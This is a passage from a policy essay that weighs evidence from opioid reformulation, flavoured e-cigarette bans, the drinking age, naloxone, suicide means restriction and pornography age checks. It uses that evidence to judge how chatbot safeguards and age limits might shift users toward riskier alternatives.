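Y(s,t) is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M(s) is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before 2010. The term α(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, and γ(t) accounts for anything that affected the whole country that year. δ(t) is the number of additional deaths per 100,000 associated with each percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009. It stayed near zero until the new tablet was introduced, then rose. In a version of the model that allowed for existing trends, the estimated effect was 2.2 to 3.6 deaths per 100,000 by 2013, depending on the other controls. At the lower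 estimate, the 0.89-point gap in misuse between Rhode Island and Illinois corresponds to about two additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely cause. Leaving Florida out of the analysis made little difference. A medical review argued that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that the slow rise in deaths from 2007 doesn't explain why deaths rose sharply after 2010, or why they rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

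Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from monthly data. They tested each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible break in the trend in heroin deaths, fitting one curve to the deaths before it and another to those after it. The clearest break came in September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated tablets. Oxycodone shipments stopped growing in the same quarter. None of the seven other opioids that the federal drug agency tracks showed a significant downturn then.

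They also found that the result depended on how easy it was to buy heroin. They sorted states by their earlier oxycodone shipments and their earlier heroin death rates, a rough measure of heroin's availability. In states that ranked high on both, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew slightly faster after the change. In the other three groups they grew more slowly, so the new tablet may have saved lives where heroin was scarce. For the country as a whole, Evans and colleagues could not detect a change in the combined death rate, which leaves room for a modest rise or fall. Their conclusion that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the tablet prevented is therefore more precise than their statistics allow.

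Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped using drugs. The respondents were in treatment, so they were probably more dependent than most users. Evans and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of Americans who used painkillers recreationally between 2010 and 2014 had ever used heroin.

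A small share of users can cancel a large benefit if the alternative is dangerous enough. Suppose that safeguards drive a share s of users to a product that is R times as harmful as the original, but prevent a share e of the harm among those who stay. Total harm then rises if

s > e / (R − 1 + e)

Suppose, using invented values, that the safeguards prevent 40% of the harm to users who stay (e = 0.4) and that the alternative is 10 times as harmful as the chatbot without safeguards (R = 10). The safeguards then do more harm than good once just over 4% of users leave for the alternative. If the alternative is only twice as harmful, the threshold is about 29%.

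The harm from the new tablet appears to have grown with time. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, later rose disproportionately in the areas most exposed to the change. They argue that the change drove people into an illegal market, where the drugs then became deadlier. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that between 2009 and 2017 overdose deaths grew by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected. Other differences between states may also have widened that gap over eight years, so the tablet's share of it is uncertain. Still, a study that ended in 2013 would have found no net effect on overdose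 deaths and missed any later increase.

### Flavoured e-cigarettes: fewer vapers, perhaps more smokers

A ban on flavoured e-cigarettes is a feature restriction. Shops can still sell e-cigarettes, but not in the fruit and sweet flavours that appeal to teenagers. Some people may smoke instead. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) cites a survey in which experts, on average, put the years of healthy life lost to vaping at 37% of those lost to smoking. By that estimate, one additional smoker cancels the benefit of 2.7 fewer vapers.

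The argument over whether this happens began in San Francisco, which banned all flavoured tobacco in 2018. Friedman (2021), in *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales*, compared the city's high school students with those in seven other districts and found that the ban was associated with doubled odds of recent smoking. Liu, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Youth tobacco use before and after flavoured tobacco sales restrictions in Oakland*, objected that the survey took place before the city enforced the ban. Only 17% of shops were complying in December 2018, according to Massachusetts General Hospital, where one of these critics works. The review *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery* records Friedman's reply that the association held when measured from the date the law took effect. The critics' case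 is stronger, because a shortage of flavours can hardly have doubled smoking if five shops in six were still selling them.

Later studies have much more data. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026) used US retail sales from 2018 to 2023 in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*. For every small e-cigarette pod that went unsold because of flavour restrictions, people bought 11 to 15 additional cigarettes. Some of the increase was in brands that underage smokers favour. Davis and colleagues found that restrictions in Canadian provinces raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. Canada had already banned menthol cigarettes and required plain packaging, so strict tobacco rules did not stop people from switching. But sales data can't show who smoked the cigarettes, and the buyers may have been adults who would otherwise have quit. The Canadian figures also record shipments from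 manufacturers and importers, and shipments fluctuate for other reasons.

*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used surveys to compare smoking by age group in six states that restricted e-cigarette flavours and in states that did not. Smoking fell in both sets of states, but among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell less where flavours were restricted. In 2023, the smoking rate for this age group in the restricting states was 3.2 percentage points higher than expected. Smoking among high school students was also higher than expected in 2021, but the difference was no longer significant in 2023.

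The finding for young adults depends partly on whether one measures the fall in smoking in percentage points or in relative terms. In the raw averages, smoking dropped from 6.7% to 3.8% in the states with restrictions and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The second drop is twice as large in percentage points, but the relative drops are close, at 43% and 48%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking may have been nearing a floor in the states that restricted flavours, and that the pandemic may have affected states differently. However, the increases were largely among people who vaped or used to vape, as one would expect if people were replacing vaping with smoking.

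The strongest evidence against substitution, where young people switch from vaping to smoking, comes from California. San Diego State University (SDSU, 2026) describes a study of more than 2.8 million pupils that found less vaping after local flavour bans and no increase in smoking. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Local flavor bans followed by big drops in youth e-cig use* (Glantz, 2026), vaping fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the 0.2-point change in smoking was too small to distinguish from zero. After four years, vaping was 9.3 points lower in places with bans. Glantz, a retired professor who studies tobacco control, sees this as further proof that bans work.

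Age is a better explanation than menthol restrictions for why Californian pupils did not switch to cigarettes. Few schoolchildren smoke now, while young adults can buy cigarettes more easily. Many of the Californian bans came to cover menthol as well, but Friedman and colleagues found that most of the additional cigarettes sold elsewhere were not menthol, and those would have remained on sale in California too. However, *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* reports an unintended effect alongside a fall of 1.2 to 2.5 points in frequent vaping among young people. Davis and colleagues describe that effect as a move towards cigarettes that included high school students.

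Dividing the rise in smoking by the fall in vaping gives how harmful vaping would have to be, relative to smoking, for a ban to do more good than harm. The first row uses a survey of 376,963 people that *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* summarises. The next three come from Cheng and colleagues, and the last from the Californian study.

| Group | Change in vaping (points) | Change in smoking (points) | Harm of vaping at which a ban breaks even |
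| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, ages 18 to 29, daily use | −3.6 | +2.2 | 61% of smoking |
| Six states, ages 18 to 24, 2022 | −6.7 | +2.7 | 40% |
| Six states, high school students, 2021 | −1.9 (not significant) | +1.8 | 95% |
| Six states, high school students, 2023 | −2.7 (not significant) | +0.6 (not significant) | 22% |
| California, school pupils | −2.4 | +0.2 (not significant) | 8% |

If the experts' average of 37% is right, the bans harmed young adults, though only barely by the 2022 figures, and benefited Californian pupils. The calculation leaves out how long people keep vaping or smoking, and several of its inputs are statistically weak.

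### A drinking age that many people ignore

Americans under 21 cannot legally buy alcohol, but many drink anyway. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, measured the effect of this limit by comparing people just under 21 with people just over it. The two groups are much alike, except that only the older one can legally buy alcohol, so if drinking and deaths jump at exactly 21, legal access is the likely cause.

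At age 21, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and the death rate rose by 9%. The drinking-age law therefore prevented only about a sixth of drinking days among people just under 21, yet their death rate was about 8% lower than that of people just over 21. The working-paper version of *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* reports increases at 21 of 14% in road deaths, 30% in alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths, and 15% in suicides.

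DeSimone's *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* re-examined these results. Deaths whose records did not mention alcohol hardly changed at age 21, which supports the view that alcohol caused the jump in deaths at that age. The effect on road deaths was not statistically significant over the whole period, because the estimates became much less precise during the financial crisis, but it has been highly significant since 2010. The effect on suicide has shrunk.

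The drinking age limit may also postpone deaths instead of preventing them. If people drink recklessly whenever they first gain legal access, a drinking age of 18 would move the jump in deaths to 18. Comparing deaths just before and after one birthday can't rule this out. But studies of the 1980s, when states changed their drinking ages at different times, also linked higher limits to less drinking and fewer traffic accidents, so the limit probably does prevent some deaths.

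### Safer ways to use opioids

In opioid agonist treatment, people who depend on heroin take a steady dose of a longer-acting opioid, methadone or buprenorphine, under medical care. *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality* (Santo et al., 2021) pooled 15 randomised trials and 36 cohort studies, which follow patients without assigning treatment at random. In the cohort studies, which covered about 750,000 people, the death rate during treatment was less than half the rate outside it. The risk of death was higher in the first four weeks on methadone than later in treatment. It was higher still in the four weeks after leaving treatment, when the death rate was about six times the rate later in treatment.

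People who stay in treatment may have steadier lives than those who drop out, which could explain part of the difference in deaths. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the trials in question recorded too few deaths to show whether treatment itself made the difference. Leaving treatment is also plausibly dangerous because people lose their tolerance, and a dose they once survived can kill them.

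Supervised injection sites let people inject illegal drugs while staff watch for overdoses. Vancouver's site, Insite, opened in 2003. *Reduction in overdose mortality after the opening of North America's first medically supervised safer injecting facility* (Marshall and colleagues, 2011) found that the rate of overdose deaths then fell by 35% within 500 metres of the site, compared with 9% in the rest of the city. The evidence comes from one neighbourhood, and the result only just reached statistical significance. Critics also pointed to a police operation that had begun there earlier in 2003 and might have driven drug users elsewhere.

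Ontario later passed a law that forced supervised drug-use sites within 200 metres of a school or child-care centre to close by the end of March 2025. The province replaced most of them with treatment hubs that do not supervise drug use. Opioid deaths in Canada were already falling in 2024, so simply comparing deaths before and after the closures would be misleading. A fair test would compare neighbourhoods that lost a site with similar ones that kept theirs.

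### Does safer use encourage more use?

Opponents of harm reduction argue that people take more risks when the risks are smaller. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument about car safety rules in 1975, suggesting that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully. For chatbots, the worry would be that handling crises well encourages distressed people to rely on them more.

Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, provides the most direct test. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) compared US states that made naloxone easier to obtain at different times. After the laws changed, opioid-related emergency visits and theft rose in cities, but opioid deaths did not fall overall. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. Doleac and Mukherjee argue that naloxone encouraged opioid use by making it less frightening, and that surviving users went on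 to use again.

The rise in emergency visits is weak evidence for this, since people whom naloxone saves may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died. The rise in Midwestern deaths would be more troubling if fentanyl had not been spreading through the region when the laws changed. The study also measures the effect of laws, not how much naloxone reached drug users. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees et al., 2019) found that similar laws reduced opioid deaths by around a tenth. Walley and colleagues (2013) studied actual distribution in Massachusetts and found lower overdose death rates in communities whose programmes had trained people to use naloxone, with the lowest rates where they had trained the most.

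The objection is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence that the harm it describes outweighs the lives saved. Naloxone causes withdrawal in people who depend on opioids, so few would seek it out for pleasure. The objection would apply more strongly to a safeguard that also made the product more attractive, as making a chatbot warmer and more attentive might.

### Why the results differed

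The danger of the nearest alternative seems to have mattered more than whether people faced a ban or a safer product. A 20-year-old who couldn't buy beer could drink less or get the same beer from an older friend. Someone who could no longer crush OxyContin could buy heroin. In the terms of the earlier model, h(m) was far higher for the painkiller than for alcohol, so great harm resulted even when m was small. For chatbots, this favours limits when users would probably turn to a friend or a similar product with good safeguards, and counts against limits when they would probably turn to an app without any.

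Dependence affects how many people look for an alternative. Most 20-year-olds don't depend on alcohol, but the OxyContin users in treatment depended on opioids, and hardly any of them quit. A rule can also affect beginners and existing users in opposite ways. In a study described by Davis and colleagues, 17- and 18-year-olds in Canadian provinces that barred e-cigarette sales to minors became less likely to start smoking but also less likely to stop. An age limit on companion chatbots could have a similarly mixed effect, but the GUARD Act treats new and existing users alike.

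Minimum ages for e-cigarettes are the closest match to an age limit on chatbots. States introduced them at different times between 2010 and 2016 (Pesko, 2022, *Effects of E-Cigarette Minimum Legal Sales Ages on Youth Tobacco Use*), which gives researchers a natural experiment. Davis and colleagues report that studies of these limits typically find that young people treat cigarettes and e-cigarettes as substitutes. They also cite a review in which 15 of 21 population-level studies found some evidence that restricting access to e-cigarettes increased smoking among young people.

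How well a restriction works also depends on how hard it is to evade. Some OxyContin users learned to defeat the new tablet by baking, freezing or soaking it, but this was probably too much work for most. School vaping bans are much easier to evade. *School Vaping Bans and Youth E-Cigarette Use* found little evidence that they reduce vaping and some signs that pupils move to smaller devices. Cheng and colleagues note that when federal regulators restricted flavours in cartridge-based e-cigarettes in 2020, teenagers quickly switched to disposable ones, which the rule did not cover. A law that covers only companion chatbots leaves a similar gap, since a teenager can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character. Typing a false birth date takes less effort than finding an older friend to buy beer, so a chatbot limit with weak age checks would probably prevent less use than the drinking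 age does.

Harm reduction also depends on who supplies the safer option. Doctors prescribe methadone and nurses supervise injections, and neither group earns more when a patient uses more heroin. They can also refer a patient to other care. A chatbot user who wants a safer chatbot usually has to get it from a company that benefits when people keep talking to it.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

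Chatbots share that conflict of interest with OxyContin, though not with methadone, because Purdue also designed the safeguard for its own product. DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) examined more than 80 of the company's internal documents in *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*. Purdue first proposed a harder-to-crush tablet to protect its patents against a cheaper generic from a rival, Endo. It slowed the work after winning its court case against Endo in 2006, and returned to it in 2009, once changes in regulation meant that a new tablet could keep competitors out.

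The new tablet still made OxyContin harder to misuse. Purdue's motives affected when the safeguard arrived more than whether it worked as designed. But the company could count less misuse of OxyContin as a success while the heroin deaths were recorded in someone else's statistics. OpenAI or Character.AI could similarly report fewer harmful conversations because the users in most danger had left. Purdue needed US Food and Drug Administration approval to sell the new tablet, whereas under California's SB 1119 a chatbot company assesses its own product before release.

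A chatbot can respond normally to most people and differently to someone in crisis, whereas the new OxyContin was equally hard for everyone to crush. Tailoring responses this way should drive fewer users away, provided the chatbot recognises the crisis. Losing a chatbot also doesn't lower a person's tolerance to a drug, so the sixfold death rate after methadone treatment can't be used to judge how dangerous it is to lose a companion.

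The hardest gap to fill is the lack of data on chatbots. Researchers knew that heroin was deadlier than OxyContin, and they could trace the move from one to the other because American death certificates list the drugs involved. Nobody has ranked chatbots by danger in a comparable way, and death certificates don't record which ones a person used.

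## Limiting access to means of suicide

The strongest evidence that limiting access saves lives comes from suicide prevention. Means restriction makes a method of suicide less deadly or harder to reach for a whole population, for example by changing a product, banning it or building a barrier. Means restriction would achieve little if people simply switched to another method, as some OxyContin users switched to heroin. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, summarised 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and found that several kinds of restriction reduce deaths. However, they rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality, and almost all the studies are observational, because researchers cannot randomly assign gas supplies or bridges to people.

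### Removing a poison from everyday products

British homes once used coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. From 1958, suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide or switched to natural gas. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) compared the timing of this change with suicide rates from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by domestic gas fell sharply in every age group and both sexes as the gas became less poisonous.

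*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that gas suicides in England and Wales fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 people between 1962–63 and 1970–71. The rate for all suicides fell by almost as much, from 24.15 to 16.15, so few people can have died by another method instead. However, Kreitman found that suicides by other means generally rose, markedly so in some groups.

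A better economy can't explain the overall fall, because unemployment was rising. Kreitman and Platt report in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by means other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980. Unemployment might therefore explain some of the deaths that look like substitution, though any two rates that rise over the same decades will be correlated.

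Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s, and about 80% of suicides there involved pesticides. The government had been banning the most toxic products since the 1980s, and by 2005 the annual number of suicides was 44% lower than in 1995. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examines a second round of bans, which removed three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. In 2015, police records showed 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from the 2001–2010 trend, a reduction of 51%, and 495 fewer suicides overall.

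Substitution of other methods may have offset about 42% of the reduction in pesticide deaths. The rate of suicide by other methods rose only slightly, from 9.9 per 100,000 in 2011 to 10.1 in 2015, but it had been falling before then. If that decline had continued, there would have been 394 fewer deaths by other methods in 2015. The offset was smaller if the decline was about to end anyway. The bans seem to have done farmers little harm, since average rice yields rose over the period.

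### Smaller packs and barriers

In 1998, the UK limited the pack size of paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used quarterly records from England and Wales to compare deaths in the 11 years after the law with the number projected without it. Suicides and probable suicides with the drug were 43% below the projection, or 765 fewer deaths. The law apparently made overdoses less deadly but not less common. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, counted about 567 hospital visits a year for non-fatal overdoses in Oxford before the law and 602 after it.

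Other researchers doubt that the law caused the fall in deaths. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) discusses a study whose researchers found little evidence that the law was responsible, although annual deaths fell from 212 to 154. Deaths from other drugs were falling too. Hawton and colleagues adjusted for that decline, and their estimate hardly changed. However, the sudden drop disappears from their data if they date the change to January 1998, when manufacturers began altering the packs, and studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. The law probably saved lives, but the figure of 765 is uncertain. Hawton and colleagues could not directly estimate how many people switched to other methods, though suicides overall did not rise.

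Barriers at places where people have repeatedly died by suicide offer a more direct test, because researchers can count deaths at other sites. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 before-and-after studies, most of them about bridges. Where authorities had restricted access without taking other measures, suicides at the site fell by 91%. Deaths at nearby sites of the same type did not change. Deaths at sites of other or unspecified types were 19% higher, but this estimate is uncertain, with a range from a 10% fall to a 58% rise.

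An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers found more displacement. According to Lim and colleagues, it found that suicides fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at sites without them, for a net fall of 28%. Too and colleagues trace the rise mainly to one Canadian study. A follow-up to that study, with more years of data, found no change at other sites.

Too and colleagues found no measurable change in total suicides, but they could hardly have expected one, because such places account for about 1% of suicides in Australia. Their better evidence is that deaths by the same method, at all sites combined, fell by 23%.

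### Where other methods rose

Subtracting deaths by the restricted method from all suicides shows how much deaths by other methods changed. The table does this with rates that Lim and colleagues collected, all per 100,000 people. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Measure | Restricted method | Other methods | All suicides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas, England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.7 | +0.7 | −8.0 |
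| Gas, Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Gas, Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| Gas, Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.6 | +5.9 | +5.3 |
| Car exhaust, England and Wales, 1992 to 1998 | −1.5 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Pesticides, South Korea, 2011 to 2013 | −2.6 | −2.1 | −4.6 |

In Belgium, suicides by other methods rose by nearly ten times as much as gas suicides fell, so people switching from gas can't account for most of the increase. Scotland is a stronger counterexample to means restriction, because suicides by other methods rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, which is consistent with substantial substitution. In India, pesticide suicides fell by 48% between 2001 and 2014, but suicides by another method rose so quickly that the overall rate probably did not fall.

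Lim and colleagues looked across 29 measures for signs that deaths shifted to other methods. If every death prevented led to a death by another method, a line through their data would have a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. They conclude that changes in other methods were coincidental. However, their test could miss partial substitution. They predicted the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, whose rates fluctuated widely for unrelated reasons, and such fluctuations pull the slope towards zero.

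Young people appear to switch methods more often than older people, which matters for rules aimed at minors. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* (2001) examined the years when new cars in England and Wales began to produce less toxic exhaust. It found that suicides by this method fell in every age group, but the overall suicide rate among young people did not, because another method became more common. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000), a reanalysis of the gas case, likewise found partial substitution among women and younger men but very little among older men.

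Researchers have also studied the reverse case, in which a new method spreads. If people merely switched methods, total suicides would stay level. *Suicide epidemics* examined three such periods in England and Wales and in Taiwan, counting men and women separately, and found that total suicides rose in five of the six cases. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, suicides by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods fell by only 0.9.

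### Why most people did not switch

Suicidal crises are often short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* describes the main aim of means restriction as delaying an attempt until the period of high risk has passed. Some arithmetic shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose crises end at a constant rate and last T on average. If reaching an alternative takes time d, the share of people still in crisis by then is

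e^(−d/T)

If T is one hour (an invented figure) and the alternative is three hours away, only 5% are still in crisis by the time they could reach it. During that time, a person can also talk to someone. Crisis lines such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans (116 123) in the UK and Ireland answer at any hour.

The delay does not remove the cause of the crisis. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* found high rates of repeat poisoning among Australian hospital patients and concluded that smaller packs were unlikely to change those rates. These patients need care after they leave hospital as well as protection during the crisis.

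An alternative method also has to be acceptable to the person. In the gas case, doctors prescribed potentially dangerous medicines to older men more often than to younger men, yet overdose deaths among older men rose only slightly. Access to another method was evidently not enough to make them use it. Too and colleagues suggest that a place may have a reputation or a personal meaning that other places lack.

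People who switch to another method may survive because it is less lethal. According to *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, suicides in Samoa rose after one pesticide arrived and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. In the earlier model, this means h(m) was lower than the original rate, whereas for OxyContin it was higher.

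Finally, these measures covered everyone. Gas suppliers did not have to identify households with someone at risk, and nobody could keep the old gas by lying about their age. Incomplete coverage weakens the effect. Australia required cleaner exhausts from 1986, but only in new cars. About ten years later, many older cars were still on the road, and suicides by car exhaust were 36% higher.

### How much of this applies to chatbots

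None of the four main cases barred a category of people from a product. British households kept their gas, shoppers could still buy painkillers, farmers could use other pesticides and pedestrians could still cross the bridges. The closest equivalent for chatbots is a behaviour-level safeguard under which everyone can still talk to the chatbot, but it gives nobody instructions for suicide or encouragement to attempt it.

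Some countries tried restricting who could buy a pesticide by requiring an occupational licence. Lim and colleagues found that bans reduced pesticide suicides more consistently than licences did. After Britain and Ireland introduced licences for one product, deaths from it seemed to rise, though the numbers were small. Deaths fell substantially after Finland introduced a similar rule. This limited evidence favours changing what is on sale over restricting who may buy it.

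Restricting chatbots is less effective than restricting gas because information is not itself a means of suicide, and someone who can't get it from one chatbot can ask another within seconds. In the same invented example of a one-hour crisis, 99% of people would still be in crisis after a 30-second delay. A safeguard in one chatbot would therefore do much less than the same safeguard in every major chatbot. Even then, people could use search engines or run models on their own computers.

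Information can still influence what people do. Gunnell and colleagues report interviews with 60 patients who had survived overdoses. Most had used paracetamol because it was readily available, but the media or the internet had influenced some in choosing it. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet* describes a near tripling of suicides by one method in Germany between 2007 and 2015. National trends can't show what the people who died had read. But other users have little need for such information, so having a chatbot withhold it from everyone can be worthwhile even if this prevents only a small share of deaths.

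Removing carbon monoxide from household gas took away nothing people needed, but some people in crisis confide only in a chatbot and would lose that support if they were excluded. Studies of means restriction can't show whether losing the chatbot would lead them to better help or to none, because the people in those studies did not lose a source of support.

Limits on antidepressants for young people are a closer match to restrictions on chatbots, since regulators feared that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts in some young patients. Steeg and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that restricting these prescriptions for people under 20 reduced suicides or hospital visits for self-harm. The review included only two studies, though one covered 23 countries. Its findings suggest that keeping a group away from a product that may both help and harm them does not reliably save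 lives.

Removing dangerous outputs would not satisfy people who see attachment to chatbots as the main danger, and encouragement in a conversation is much harder to define than carbon monoxide in gas. But if attachment is the danger, the gas case suggests changing how companion chatbots behave towards adults as well as minors.

The evidence on means restriction therefore supports removing specific dangerous outputs for all users more directly than it supports barring people from conversation. It does not support a chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, since that would remove possible help along with the danger. California's SB 243, whose suicide protocol covers users of every age, comes fairly close to the gas model. New York's new law does not, because adults who prove their age lose its protection against features that promote suicide.

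## Age checks on pornography and playing-time limits on games

Online age checks resemble chatbot limits more closely than smaller packs of painkillers do, because someone who can't open one pornography site can try another within seconds. Since January 2023, 25 American states have introduced laws that require pornography sites to verify that their users are adults, and Britain began enforcing a national rule in July 2025. China and South Korea had earlier limited how long or how late children could play online games.

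Sites that used the age checks lost much of their traffic, but many visitors got round the checks or went to sites without them. Researchers found no fall in heavy gaming in China after its 2019 limit on playing time, and only small or short-lived effects from South Korea's limits.

### Building a stand-in for Louisiana

Louisiana's law, the first such law in the United States, covers sites whose content is more than a third pornographic. Pornhub, the largest such site, added age checks in Louisiana but blocked everyone, including adults, in most of the other states that passed similar laws. XVideos, its biggest rival, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used the sites' different responses to find out where people went. It tracked Google searches for both sites and for virtual private networks (VPNs),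 services that let a user in Texas appear to be in another state or country.

To measure a law's effect, they needed to estimate what people would have searched for without it. Any single neighbouring state might differ from Louisiana in too many ways. The synthetic control method instead builds a stand-in from a weighted mix of states without the law, choosing the mix that best matches Louisiana's past. The weights w(j) are those that minimise

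Σ v(m) · [Y(L,m) − Σ w(j)·Y(j,m)]²

Y(L,m) is Louisiana's search score in week m before the law, and Y(j,m) is the score in state j that week. The inner sum runs over states and the outer sum over weeks, and v(m) lets some weeks count more than others. The state weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The estimated effect is the average gap between Louisiana and its stand-in after the law takes effect.

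An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), lists the states combined to form the stand-in for Louisiana. For Pornhub searches, the stand-in was 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, with small amounts of five other states. On Google's scale, where 100 marks the week with the most searches, Louisiana's Pornhub searches fell about 35 points below the stand-in, while its XVideos searches rose about 24 points above it.

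To analyse all the states together, the researchers used a related method that accounts for laws that started at different times. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. More than half of the additional VPN searches came in the first month, as would be expected if people searched for a VPN once and then kept using it.

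Lang and colleagues registered their hypotheses in May 2023, after seeing Louisiana's results, so only the later states properly test them. They also dropped some of the search terms they had planned to study. But they repeated the analysis with different dates, methods and groups of states, producing 3,200 estimates. The direction of the effect on searches for Pornhub and XVideos was the same in at least 98% of them. The exceptions all came from analyses that dated a law from its passage rather than from the day it took effect.

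Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so its loss was larger than XVideos's gain even though the percentage changes were similar. If Pornhub begins with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, they end with about 147 and 148. The total falls by roughly a quarter, from 400 to 295, and XVideos gains about a third of what Pornhub lost. However, these two sites make up only about 40% of the market, and the figures count searches rather than visits. Google also locates people by their internet address, so a Texan using a VPN can disappear from the Texas figures while watching as much as before.

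### Where the hours went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The panel company knew where members lived and recorded their visits even when they used a VPN. The researchers compared members in states where Pornhub had shut down with members in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after.

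Total time on pornography sites fell by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours previously spent on the top 25 sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites without restrictions and 10 stopped. No measurable share moved to obscure sites outside the top 25.

Leaving out the sites that never complied gives a fairer picture of how people respond to a restriction. About 59% of the time spent on restricted sites stayed there, 21% moved elsewhere and 21% stopped. These shares roughly match k, m and the quitters in the first section's model, though they count hours instead of people. With that model's invented harm rates of 10 for the original product and 20 for the alternatives, harm would be about 10, the same as with no rule. If the alternatives were no more harmful than the original, harm would fall by about a fifth.

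The VPN share is an inference, because Brown and colleagues could see that 46% of the time on Pornhub remained after the shutdown but not whether a member was using a VPN. Some people may have been looking at the page that announced the shutdown, but such visits should become rarer as people learn about the block, and the remaining time did not shrink. The records also omit private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones.

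All the panel members were adults, so the study measured the laws' effects on people the laws were not meant to keep out. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may behave similarly. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children, where some of the viewers may have been children. Total viewing did not fall by more than 15% in any group the researchers examined.

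Google's data don't include ages, and neither study measured harm. A 10% fall in viewing would be a success if 11-year-olds no longer saw violent pornography, but it would achieve little if the only people who stopped were 40-year-olds who disliked showing their passports. Traffic figures also can't show whether a teenager who moved to another site saw something worse there. Because Pornhub blocked everyone in most of these states, adults who were willing to prove their age had the same reason to use a VPN as minors did. An age check that adults can pass might lead fewer people to circumvent it.

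### Britain enforces its rule nationally

Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites that host users' videos to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Asking users to type in a birth date does not qualify. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, counts more than 69 million completed checks on 32 pornography, social media, dating and other services in the second half of 2025. That was 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

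The law quickly reduced traffic. BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* also reports Ofcom's finding that visits to pornography sites in general fell by almost a third in three months. Pornhub's loss was much larger, so many of its former visitors were probably using other sites or VPNs. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* describes a surge in the use of software to get round the restrictions.

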